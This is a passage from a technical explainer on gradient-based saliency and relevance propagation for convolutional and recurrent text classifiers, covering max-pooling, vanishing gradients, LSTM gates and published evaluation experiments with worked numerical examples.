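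They also differentiated a different quantity, the training loss, with the opposite of the network's answer treated as the correct label. Using the network's own answer as the label would have given very faint maps for confident predictions, as happens when the probability is differentiated. The saliency of a sentence was the absolute value of the dot product between this gradient and the sentence's embedding, which is gradient times input without its sign.

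To test the selection without human annotators, they trained a separate, simple classifier on full reviews and then gave it only the extracted sentences. Its accuracy was 83.04% on full reviews, 81.71% on the two most salient sentences of each review, 74.48% on two random sentences, and 68.62% on the first and last sentences. Sentences chosen by applying the same saliency method to a much simpler network, which just added up word embeddings, gave 80.39%. When the extracts were limited to a fifth of each review, the convolutional network's lead was larger, with 82.84% against the simpler network's 79.70%.

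The extracted sentences clearly express the reviewer's opinion, and the published examples leave out plot summaries and remarks about where the reviewer saw the film. But the second classifier measures how much sentiment the sentences carry, not how much the first network relied on them.

### What text filters detect

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied filters of two to four words in networks that classified the sentiment of reviews of films, electronic products and businesses. They corrected, in several ways, the usual view that each filter detects one family of phrases and that max-pooling passes on the phrases that matter. Each correction affects how to read a saliency map.

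Max-pooling always returns a maximum, even when no phrase suits the filter. In a positive review of a product that "fits perfectly", one filter associated with the negative class returned "looking and offers" because nothing scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues call such phrases accidental. They set a threshold for each filter, based on how well its values predicted the network's output, and replaced values below it with zero. This discarded about 44% of the pooled values in the film-review network, and accuracy rose slightly. An accidental phrase with a positive activation receives gradient just as a meaningful one does, so an unfiltered map is likely to highlight some phrases the network doesn't need.

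A single filter can also respond to quite different phrases. One positive filter in the network for business reviews detected phrases like "was super intriguing", but also "go wrong when" and "go wrong pairing". In these reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". A map that highlights "go wrong" in a glowing review could therefore be faithful, although most readers would think it was a mistake.

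Negation is the most serious problem for saliency maps. Some filters give a large negative weight to words like "not". In the network for electronics, "is surprisingly good" scored 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 = 9.42 on one filter, while "is not good" scored 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 = 1.70. If another phrase in the review scores above 1.70, "is not good" is not the maximum, and none of its words gets any gradient from this filter. "Not" therefore gets zero even though it lowered the phrase's score. Setting its embedding to zero would raise the score to 5.10 and might make the phrase the maximum, so occlusion can detect an effect that the gradient misses. A different filter may still detect "not" as a sign of a negative review.

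*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) questions whether the highest value of each filter is always the most useful one to keep. When its networks kept the second, third or a later-ranked value instead, accuracy varied without any clear pattern. This result does not change which words influence the score in a network that does keep the highest value.

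### Average and maximum compared

Both kinds of network end with a weighted sum of pooled feature maps. Average-pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient, so the variation in a Grad-CAM map comes from the activations. Max-pooling sends all of a feature map's gradient to one position. This would also happen in an image network with global max-pooling, so the contrast between the two tasks is partly due to the type of pooling commonly used for each.

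Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients produces an incorrect map for the example sentence. The gradients for the three windows are 0, 1 and 0, so their average is 1/3. Multiplying the activations by this average gives about 0.07 for "a truly", 0.30 for "truly dull" and 0.13 for "dull plot". The first and third windows get positive values even though they had no influence on the score. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the correct values, which are 0, 0.9 and 0.

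An image map marks a place, but the reader must guess whether the colour, texture or shape there mattered. A sentence map marks the phrases that max pooling selected. The reader can see the words in those phrases, but the map doesn't show which other phrases they outscored.

Neither kind of map shows how the parts combine. In the simplest networks of both kinds, the contributions of cells or phrases add up to the class score, but only at the last step, after earlier layers have combined pixels into a cell's value or words into a window's. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021) makes this point about relevance propagation in text networks. That method also follows the largest value at each max-pooling step, and it cannot separate the effect of single words from the joint effect of a phrase. Likewise, a map that highlights a bicycle's wheels and handlebars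 could come from a network that needs both or from one for which either is enough. To tell these apart, a developer has to cover each part alone, then both together, and compare the scores.

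## How does a recurrent network's gradient score each time step?

In a recurrent network that classifies from its last hidden state, a word's gradient depends largely on how far the word is from the end of the sequence, whereas in a convolutional sentence classifier it depends on whether max-pooling selects a phrase that contains the word. Early words in the recurrent network often get scores near zero. Sometimes this is correct because the network has lost the information from those words, but in other cases the prediction depends on an early word despite its low score.

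### One factor for every step

Let h_t be the hidden state after step t, x_t the input at that step, and T the last step. The network applies the same function F at every step:

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

A small change in one hidden state changes the next. A grid of derivatives called the Jacobian matrix describes this effect, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two states. The chain rule multiplies these matrices together:

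∂S/∂x_t = ∂S/∂h_T × ∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) × … × ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t × ∂h_t/∂x_t

The first factor measures how the last state affects the class score, and the last factor measures how x_t affects the state at step t. T − t Jacobians lie between them, so there are 20 for a word 20 steps from the end and none for the final word.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare this repeated multiplication to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow without limit. In a linear network, the outcome depends on the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, roughly the factor by which repeated multiplication stretches or shrinks a vector. The gradient vanishes for distant steps if this eigenvalue is below 1, and can explode only if it is above 1. The usual nonlinear functions tend to shrink the product further, since the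 slope of tanh is at most 1 and the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4.

The effect is easiest to see when the hidden state is a single number and the class score is its last value:

h_t = w × h_(t−1) + u × x_t

Starting from h_0 = 0 and substituting each state into the next gives the score as a sum:

S = u × x_T + w × u × x_(T−1) + w² × u × x_(T−2) + …

The gradient for step t is therefore u × w^(T−t). The table shows its size relative to the gradient for the last step.

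| Factor per step (w) | 20 steps back | 100 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 6.7 times as large | about 14,000 times as large |

At w = 0.9, a word 20 steps back has 12% of the final word's gradient, so it looks faint on the map. Suppose u is 1, a strongly negative word 20 steps back has the value −5, and a mildly positive final word has the value 1. The early word contributes −5 × 0.12 = −0.6 and the final word contributes 1, so if every other word is neutral, the network classifies the review as positive. A reader would call this a mistake, and the map correctly shows the cause, which is the early word's small gradient. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and occlusion with a baseline of zero would give the same two contributions. The error is in the model, so changing the saliency method would not fix it.

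### What the forget gates let through

An LSTM has a second vector, the cell state c_t, which carries information between steps with less interference:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × c̃_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

Here c̃_t is the new content from the current word. The network computes the forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t at each step. Along the cell state, the derivative from one step to the next is f_t, so this part of the gradient is multiplied by the product of the forget gates. If a gate stays at 0.99 for 100 steps, 37% of this part remains, but if it stays at 0.9, only 0.003% does. Each entry of the cell state has its own forget gate, so some entries can preserve information for much longer than others. The gradient also flows through each hidden state's effect on the next step's gates.

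*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), gives a formula with faster gradient decay, which can understate how well an LSTM preserves gradients. The formula omits the terms that contain recurrent weights from the derivative of h_t with respect to h_(t−1), leaving o_t × (1 − tanh²(c_t)) × f_t. Under this formula, an output gate of 0.5 would at least halve the gradient at every step, whatever the forget gate's value. But on the direct path through the cell state, the output gate and the tanh apply only once, at the last step.

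How much of the gradient an LSTM preserves across time steps depends on training. Developers often start the forget gate with a bias of 1, as Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) did in *Why and when should you pool?* With no other input, this sets the gate to 0.73, which leaves only 0.2% of the gradient after 20 steps. Training has to raise the gate wherever the network needs a longer memory.

Newer recurrent designs also favour recent inputs. In state space models, a past token's weight is the product of one factor for each step since that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) proves that a token's influence decays exponentially with distance.

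### A stored word with no gradient

A nonlinear network can store a word perfectly and still give it almost no gradient. Consider a network with this update, again starting from zero:

h_t = tanh(2 × h_(t−1) + x_t)

Suppose the first word has the value 1 for "good" or −1 for "bad", and 20 neutral words with the value 0 follow. After "good", the state rises to 0.76, then 0.91 and 0.95, and settles at 0.96. After "bad", it settles at −0.96, so the last state shows which word came first. But once the state has settled, each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, and by the end the first word's gradient is below 10⁻¹⁵.

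This is another example of saturation, since changing the first word's value from 1 to 1.01 has no noticeable effect on the final state. Setting it to 0 would lower the final state from 0.96 to 0, so occlusion identifies the word easily. Integrated gradients should also give 0.96, but almost all of the slope lies within a few millionths of the baseline. A sum over 300 evenly spaced points would get the total badly wrong, so the completeness check is especially useful here.

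The two settled values are attractors, states to which the network returns after a small disturbance. El Hihi and Bengio explain in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* that to keep information safe from noise, the state must stay in a region where disturbances shrink at each step. The same shrinking drives the product of Jacobians to zero, so the gradient vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues also interpret a vanished gradient as a sign that the network is converging to a state it would have reached from any nearby starting point.

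In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs, two other gated designs and ungated recurrent networks on three sets of reviews. They searched each trained network for hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. For an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 such states lay along a single curve. Positive words pushed the hidden state towards one end, negative words pushed it towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. The hidden state's position along the curve was in effect a running count of positive and negative words.

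A running count does not have to fade. The researchers approximated the network by a linear one near each of these states and calculated how long a disturbance lasts. It took about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its size along the direction where it faded most slowly, and about 100 words along the next two. The average Yelp review had about 175 words, so the first word would keep about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two. Early words should therefore keep much of their gradient in such a network. The estimate is rough, because the linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step and the errors accumulated over a review.

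Counting also explains most of these networks' accuracy. A simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and slightly outperformed it on IMDB film reviews. The rest may come from handling phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. Alongside the long-lasting count, the network had short-lived components for these two words. The component for "not" fades quickly, but it changes how much the following words add to the count, so "not" can still affect the final score.

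The idea also applies to more than two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into N classes tends to store its evidence in a shape with N − 1 dimensions, a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

### Three sentences with "hate"

The first well-known saliency maps of recurrent sentiment classifiers appeared in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2015). They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 film-review sentences with sentiment labels for each sentence and the phrases within it. The models classified sentences as positive or negative with 85.0%, 87.0% and 87.8% accuracy, respectively. The maps show the absolute value of the derivative with respect to each of the 60 numbers in every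 word's embedding.

For "I hate the movie", all three models gave "hate" the largest values. The simple network also gave fairly high values to other words, while the bidirectional LSTM gave them almost none. In "I hate the movie that I saw last night", "hate" still stood out in every map, even though seven words follow it. Seven words is far too short a distance to rule out vanishing gradients in a 200-word review.

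For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple network's map highlighted only the second clause, but the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When the researchers entered "though the plot is interesting" alone, the same network confidently classified it as positive. Removing the first clause reversed the answer, so the network must have relied on that clause even though the map didn't highlight it.

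Distance alone cannot explain this, because seven words follow "hate" in both of the longer sentences. The Jacobians depend on which words come in between as well as how many there are. Saturation is one possible explanation. If "hate" had pushed the network firmly into a negative state, a small change to the word's embedding would have made little difference, and the words of the second clause could have larger gradients without changing the answer. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

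The LSTM's map emphasised the first clause of this sentence, and the bidirectional LSTM's map emphasised parts of both clauses. These maps look more sensible, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the models. The check with the second clause alone is better evidence, although it covers only one sentence and one of the three models.

### Vanishing saliency in synthetic data

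Ismail and colleagues tested whether LSTM saliency maps are generally biased towards late time steps, a bias they call vanishing saliency. They created artificial recordings of random noise, with 100 time steps and 100 features per step. To some of the features, for part of the time, they added 1 for the positive class or subtracted 1 for the negative class. This signal forms a box on a plot of features against time. An early box covered steps 0 to 30, a middle box 30 to 70 and a late box 70 to 100.

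They compared each plain gradient map R with the absolute values of the recording, using a score for overlap:

overlap = Σ min(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, Rᵢ)

The table gives the accuracy of each network, followed by the overlap of its maps. The pooled and self-attention networks combine the hidden states from all steps instead of using only the last one.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
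|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7%, 0.000 | 53.2%, 0.000 | 100.0%, 0.013 |
| LSTM with max-pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100.0%, 0.001 | 100.0%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with mean-pooling | 99.9%, 0.007 | 100.0%, 0.038 | 99.9%, 0.033 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.048 | 100.0%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100.0%, 0.103 | 100.0%, 0.124 | 100.0%, 0.110 |

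The LSTM's zero overlap on early boxes is what a faithful map should show, because the network had not learned to use the box. Its accuracy was only 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It also had not learned to use the box on three harder datasets, where its accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

The recordings with middle boxes are different, because the LSTM classified 98.6% of them correctly. It could do that only by using steps 30 to 70, since everything else was noise. Yet the overlap was again 0.000, and the published map for one of these recordings highlights only the last few steps. The map is therefore wrong if it is read as showing what the network used. The settled tanh network shows how this could happen, since the final state can depend on a signal without being sensitive to small changes in it.

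The overlap score uses the raw size of the gradients, so a map that ranked every cell correctly would still score near zero if all its values were tiny. Even on late boxes, where distance is not a problem, the LSTM scored only 0.019. Noise in the denominator also keeps scores low. If a box covered a fifth of the cells, a map with 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere would score only about 0.17. The best result in the table, 0.124, is therefore better than it looks, but the map is still far from a clear outline of the box.

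*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) repeated the test with early, intermediate and late boxes, and avoided the problem of scale by measuring how well each map ranked the cells. With ordinary training, the precision and recall of the LSTM's maps still improved as the box moved later.

### Handwritten digits and brain scans

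Ismail and colleagues then treated images of handwritten digits as sequences. An LSTM read each image from top to bottom, one row of 28 pixels at a time, and had to tell the digits 1, 6 and 7 apart. Its saliency maps faded towards the top of the image. The top bar is the main difference between a 7 and a 1, so a network that separates the two probably uses the early rows. But the researchers judged the maps by eye and did not test them by removing rows.

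The evidence from brain scans is stronger. Recordings from the Human Connectome Project gave the activity of 360 brain regions over time while people either played a guessing game for money or did a memory task. Each sequence had 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 of rest. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so those steps contained no useful information about the task. Yet more than 70% of the features that the LSTM's map ranked in the top 10% came from the rest period.

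The researchers also removed the highest-ranked features and measured the drop in accuracy. Removing the top 10% according to the LSTM's own map cut its accuracy by 2%. Removing the top 10% according to the map of a second network, an LSTM with input-cell attention, cut the first LSTM's accuracy by 6%. The second network's map was therefore better at identifying the features the first LSTM relied on. In this case, at least, the LSTM had kept some of the early information, and its own map failed to show it.

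### Changing the network or its training

Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter route to early steps. At step t, the network gathers all inputs so far into a matrix X_t with one row per step. A small network then computes several sets of attention weights:

A_t = softmax(W₂ × tanh(W₁ × X_tᵀ))

Each row of A_t has one weight for every step up to t, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Each row of the product M_t = A_t × X_t is therefore a weighted average of the inputs. The LSTM receives M_t in place of x_t. In the experiments, the researchers first averaged the rows of M_t to keep the LSTM's input the same size.

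Suppose the averaged attention weight for step 5 is 0.3 at step 100, the last step. The gradient can then pass from the class score through one LSTM update to M_100, and from there directly to x_5 with a factor of 0.3. In an ordinary LSTM, it would have to pass through 95 Jacobians. When the researchers applied attention only at the last 10 steps, the maps reached further back than those of an ordinary LSTM but still faded, so attention has to operate throughout the sequence.

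Input-cell attention requires a developer to train a new model from scratch, so it cannot repair the map of an existing one, and the new model may solve the task differently. On early boxes, it raised accuracy from 53.4% to 100%, so most of the improvement in the map there comes from the network having learned the task. Only the results on middle and late boxes compare maps from two networks that both succeeded. The benefit was also unstable. With self-attention added, the overlap was 0.124 on early boxes but 0.014 on middle ones, although accuracy was almost perfect on both.

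*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* changes how the network is trained but not its architecture. At each training step, the procedure replaces the inputs with the smallest gradients, using random values for time series and neighbouring high-scoring words for text. It then penalises the network if its output changes. The network thus learns to give small gradients to inputs it does not need. In the repeated box test, an LSTM trained this way no longer showed a bias towards late steps.

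The improvement did not carry over fully to other data. On ten synthetic datasets from a 2020 time-series benchmark, the precision of the LSTM's plain gradient maps remained below that of random scores. Results were better on text, where the researchers trained a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews and removed the words its map ranked highest. With ordinary training, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.200 for the plain gradient and 0.265 for integrated gradients, compared with 0.056 for random words. The new training raised the first two figures to 0.240 and 0.306. Even with ordinary training, then, saliency maps can identify words that affect a recurrent sentiment classifier's confidence.

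### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM has one network that reads forwards and another that reads backwards, and the usual classifier joins their final hidden states. Words at either end of the text are close to one of these states, so the gradient is weakest in the middle. If each step multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the first word of a 240-word review would keep about 10⁻¹¹ of its gradient in a forward network. In a bidirectional network, the weakest words would be about 120 steps from either end and would keep about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

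Maini and colleagues measured a recurrent network's gradients on film reviews averaging 240 words. After training on 500 reviews, gradients with respect to the hidden states in the middle had fallen to about 10⁻⁶. They recovered with more training, but only partly when data was scarce. With 1,000 training reviews, the network reached 95% accuracy on its training data while the gradient in the middle was still only 0.5% of the gradient at the end. The network could fit the training reviews using their first and last words before its gates had learned to carry information from the middle.

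To test whether the network itself ignored the middle, the researchers added unrelated Wikipedia sentences until they made up two-thirds of each training and test example. A bidirectional LSTM trained on 10,000 examples was 85.9% accurate when the review was at the end of the text, almost the same as without the added sentences. Accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing, when the review was in the middle. In a topic-classification task, the researchers also replaced short runs of words with an unknown-word marker and measured the change in the model's confidence. This form of occlusion showed the same bias toward both ends. A map that leaves the middle of a long text blank may therefore accurately describe such a network.

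These results seem to conflict with the box experiments of Ismail and colleagues, in which the bidirectional LSTM failed on early boxes. A possible explanation is that their classifier took both hidden states from the last position in the sequence. At that point the backward network has read only one step, so it would not help the classifier detect an early signal.

### Pooling over the hidden states

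Pooling gives every hidden state its own connection to the class score. With mean-pooling, the classifier uses the average of all the hidden states. In the linear example, the gradient for step t becomes:

(u/T) × (1 + w + w² + … + w^(T−t))

The 1 comes from the direct connection to h_t, and the other terms come from later hidden states that contain some of x_t. At w = 0.9, the sum is 1 for the last word, 8.9 for a word 20 steps back and almost 10 for much earlier words. The bias towards the end is gone, and the last few words now score lower than the rest because fewer hidden states contain them. Reading the text in both directions evens this out.

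Max-pooling takes the largest value of each hidden-state entry across all time steps. As in a convolutional network, only the step with that value receives the entry's gradient, but the gradient then flows back through the recurrence to earlier words, so the map can emphasise any part of a text. Attention pooling instead averages the hidden states, using weights that the network computes from them.

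In the experiments of Maini and colleagues, pooling corrected both the model and the gradient. When the review was in the middle of the Wikipedia text, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 84.1% with mean-pooling, 86.0% with max-pooling and 86.7% with attention. Occlusion no longer showed a preference for the ends of the text.

The max- and mean-pooled networks in the box experiments also reached nearly 100% accuracy, but the overlap of their maps was never above 0.067. This may be partly due to how overlap is scored. Mean-pooling over 100 steps divides the gradient from each hidden state by 100, which lowers a score based on raw size even if the map ranks the time steps perfectly. With max-pooling, the maps may also have covered only a few of the steps inside each box. Both networks had used the signal, so the low overlap comes from the map or the score rather than a loss of memory.

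### Time steps in recent work

Since 2024, researchers have continued to develop methods specifically for time series, partly because general-purpose gradient methods take little account of order. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) criticises these methods for scoring each combination of time step and feature independently, without grouping neighbouring steps into events.

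Older methods may be better than their reputation suggests, however. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies a flaw in the usual test, which removes all the highest-ranked points at once. If one point raises the predicted probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both may leave the prediction unchanged even though each affects it. Jang and colleagues instead removed the points one at a time and added up the sizes of the changes. On hospital records used to predict deaths, integrated gradients scored 0.342 on this measure, while three newer methods scored between 0.013 and 0.204.

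Integrated gradients is still weak on sequences because, with a baseline of zero, it scales all the time steps together. The pattern over time keeps its shape, so the method never measures the gradient with that pattern disrupted. The paper's method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen stretches of the recording at their real values and scales only the rest. It scored 0.366, an improvement about as large as the reported uncertainty.

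A preference for recent steps can also come from the task. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya et al., 2026) compared ten methods on convolutional networks and transformers, which don't pass gradients back through a chain of hidden states. Integrated gradients, one of the most faithful methods, spread importance evenly over a person's history when the model predicted whether they would keep watching a short video, but importance rose sharply at the most recent films when the model predicted which film they would choose next.

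## How do a recurrent network's gates change the explanation?

An LSTM's gates control how much of each word reaches the final state, and the network computes these gates from the words. A word can therefore change the class score by adding content to the memory or by opening or closing a gate on content from other words. A saliency map combines both effects into a single number per word.

Gates complicate the explanation because they multiply signals, and arithmetic alone does not determine how much of a product is due to each factor. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of −0.6, the product is −0.54. Gradient times input assigns this whole product to each factor. The derivative with respect to the gate is −0.6, so the gate's score is 0.9 × −0.6 = −0.54. The signal's score is also −0.54, so the two scores add up to −1.08, twice the actual value.

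### Sending the score backwards

Relevance propagation avoids this double counting by fixing the total in advance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. The method divides the class score among the neurons of the layer below the output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on to the inputs. A neuron's share is its relevance. If every layer passes on exactly what it received, the relevances of the inputs add up to the class score, a property called conservation.

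Each kind of layer needs its own rule. In a linear layer, neuron j has the value z_j = Σᵢ zᵢ wᵢⱼ + b_j, and the usual choice is the epsilon rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢ wᵢⱼ / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))] × R_j

Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to z_j. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 3 and −2, so the output is 6 − 2 = 4. If the output's relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2. A constant b_j of 1 would raise the output to 5, and 1 unit of relevance would stay with the constant instead of reaching the inputs.

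The small number ε keeps the fractions from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.99 give an output of 0.01, so a relevance of 1 would be split into 500 and −499. An ε of 0.1 reduces these to about 45 and −45, but the layer then passes on only 9% of the relevance, so conservation is approximate in practice.

Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function such as tanh, whereas the gradient shrinks with the function's slope. The difference is large in a saturated network. In the previous section's example of "good" followed by 20 neutral words, the gradient for "good" nearly vanished. But each neutral word has the value 0 and adds nothing inside the tanh, so all the relevance goes back to the previous state at each step until "good" receives the whole final value of 0.96.

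A ReLU has the same slope for all positive inputs, so this advantage disappears. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) notes that, as ε approaches zero, the epsilon rule gives exactly gradient times input if all activation functions are ReLUs. The two methods give different results in networks with tanh, sigmoids and products, and an LSTM has all three.

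### Dividing a product

Researchers have tried at least four rules for dividing a product's relevance between the gate and the signal. The table applies them to the gate of 0.9 and the signal of −0.6, assuming the product's relevance equals its value, −0.54.

| Rule | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | −0.54 |
| In proportion to the two values | −1.62 | +1.08 |
| In proportion to their absolute values | −0.32 | −0.22 |
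| Half each | −0.27 | −0.27 |

Every row adds up to −0.54, so we cannot tell from conservation which rule is right. The proportional rule, which comes from work on machine translation, looks the least sensible. It treats the product as a sum, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so it gives the negative signal a positive score. It also becomes unstable when the two values nearly cancel. The half-each rule comes from *RUDDER* (2018), a method that divides a predicted reward among the steps that led to it.

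In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above, so the rule accounts for the gate's value without giving the gate a score.

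Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) support the rule with a derivation in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They model the relevance of the product as sigmoid(z_g) × tanh(z_s) × c, where z_g and z_s are the values before the activation functions and c is a constant. They then approximate this expression linearly around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so that point has z_s = 0 and leaves the gate unchanged. The gate's term contains the factor tanh(0), so it is zero. The signal's term is sigmoid(z_g) × z_s × c, which is close to the whole relevance when z_s is small. At z_s = 1 it is too large, because tanh(1) is about 0.76. It would be exact if the network used ReLU or no activation function in place of tanh.

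The same paper shows that, under this rule, the relevance of content written to the cell state k steps before the end is proportional to that content times the product of the k forget gates since. This product is also the fraction of the content still in the memory, so an early word that appears faint in such a map reflects real forgetting. The derivation assumes that new content depends only on the current word, which is not true of a standard LSTM.

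The rule gives all the credit to the signal, so it misses words that act only through a gate. If "not" writes nothing to the memory and only lowers the input gate for the next word from 0.9 to 0.1, "not" gets a score of zero, although deleting it would change the output. The next word just gets a weaker score. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* avoids the problem by redesigning the network. In one variant, the forget gate is always 1, new content is always positive, and the current word has no direct connection to any gate, so credit can reach a word only through the signal. This network is less flexible than a standard LSTM, though the paper argues that it is often sufficient.

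### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues compared the rules on tasks with known answers. The network received a sequence of random numbers and had to add two of them or subtract the second from the first. Each time step had two entries. The first held the number if it was one of the two chosen, the second held it otherwise, and the unused entry was zero. An LSTM with a single hidden unit can solve both tasks. They trained 50 such networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the networks were almost perfectly accurate on test sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

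Since the networks had solved the tasks, a correct map should give each chosen number its own value, with the sign reversed for the second number in subtraction. The comparison also included contextual decomposition, an LSTM-specific method from *Beyond Word Importance* (2018). It splits every hidden state into a part due to a chosen word or phrase and a remainder, and carries both parts forward to the end of the sequence. The phrase's score is its part of the last hidden state multiplied by the classifier's weights. The method can score whole phrases and interactions between words, but it needs a separate run for every word or phrase.

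The table shows the average correlation between each method's scores and the two numbers. The last column gives the share of all relevance, ignoring signs, that fell on the two chosen numbers in subtraction.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| All to the signal | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
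| Occlusion | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |
| Half each | 0.29 and 0.51 | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
| Proportional | 0.01 and 0.10 | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |

Addition does not depend on order, so a network can sum the first entries. In subtraction, the network has to keep track of which number came first, and it uses its gates to do so. Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail only on subtraction.

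For occlusion, the researchers suggest that the network behaves unpredictably when one of the two chosen numbers is missing because both were always present in training. That does not explain why 75% of the relevance fell on numbers that should not matter. Another likely cause is that every step in the training data contained one nonzero number, so blanking any step, even an irrelevant one, creates a pair of zeros that never appeared in training. The pair does no harm if the network only adds up first entries, but it can disturb gates that depend on the sequence.

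Arras and colleagues attribute contextual decomposition's problems to saturated gates. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that the method divides a curved function's output between two parts of its input by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive. If both parts are 2, the output is tanh(4), or 0.999, and each part receives 0.50, although either alone would have produced 0.96. The two shares add up to the output but describe the function poorly, and the errors can accumulate over a sequence.

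Gate saturation probably helps gradient times input. When a gate is close to 0 or 1, its activation function is almost flat, so little gradient flows back through the gate and most of the credit goes to the signal, even without a special rule for assigning it.

The tasks also favour rules that ignore gates, because they define the correct map as one that credits the two values and gives no credit to whatever determines which values the network uses. The researchers left out explicit markers for the chosen numbers because nobody knows what score a marker should get. The half-each and proportional rules clearly fail to recover the values, but the experiment cannot show whether a method should have given the gates some credit.

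### Removing words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues then studied the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The network chose the correct one of five sentiment classes for 46.3% of full sentences. Arras and colleagues scored the words of 1,849 sentences with respect to the correct class. In sentences that the network had classified correctly, they removed up to three words, starting with the highest score, and measured how far accuracy fell. In sentences it had misclassified, they started with the lowest score, to test whether the network would classify a sentence correctly once words that counted against the correct class were removed.

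They scaled the results so that removing random words counts as 0 and removing words in the order given by occlusion counts as 100. Occlusion here uses the drop in the class's probability, not in its score.

| Method | Highest score first | Lowest score first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (squared) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Half each | −3 | 3 |
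| All to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |

The rule that gives everything to the signal almost matches occlusion at finding the words that support a class, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass, while occlusion runs the model again for every word. The half-each rule is no better than chance. The plain gradient does worse than chance in the second column because its scores have no sign, so the lowest ones fall on words like "the" rather than on words that count against the class.

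Occlusion's score of 100 is a reference point and doesn't prove that its maps are correct, because the test, like occlusion, removes words and measures the change. Contextual decomposition has no such advantage, yet it does well here after failing at subtraction. This may be because LSTMs for sentiment, as the previous section described, mostly keep a running count of positive and negative words, which resembles addition. A method can do well on most reviews and still be wrong for the few sentences in which word order matters.

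### "Not good" in a signed map

Negation is one such case, and signed maps are most useful there. Arras and colleagues (2017) explained sentences with respect to the class "very negative". The score of "not" or "n't" was positive before words such as "funny" and "good", where negation makes the sentence more negative, and negative before "waste" and "horrible", where it softens the criticism. In a sentence complaining that a film was not thrilling, the plain gradient highlighted "thrilling" without showing whether the word counted for or against the class.

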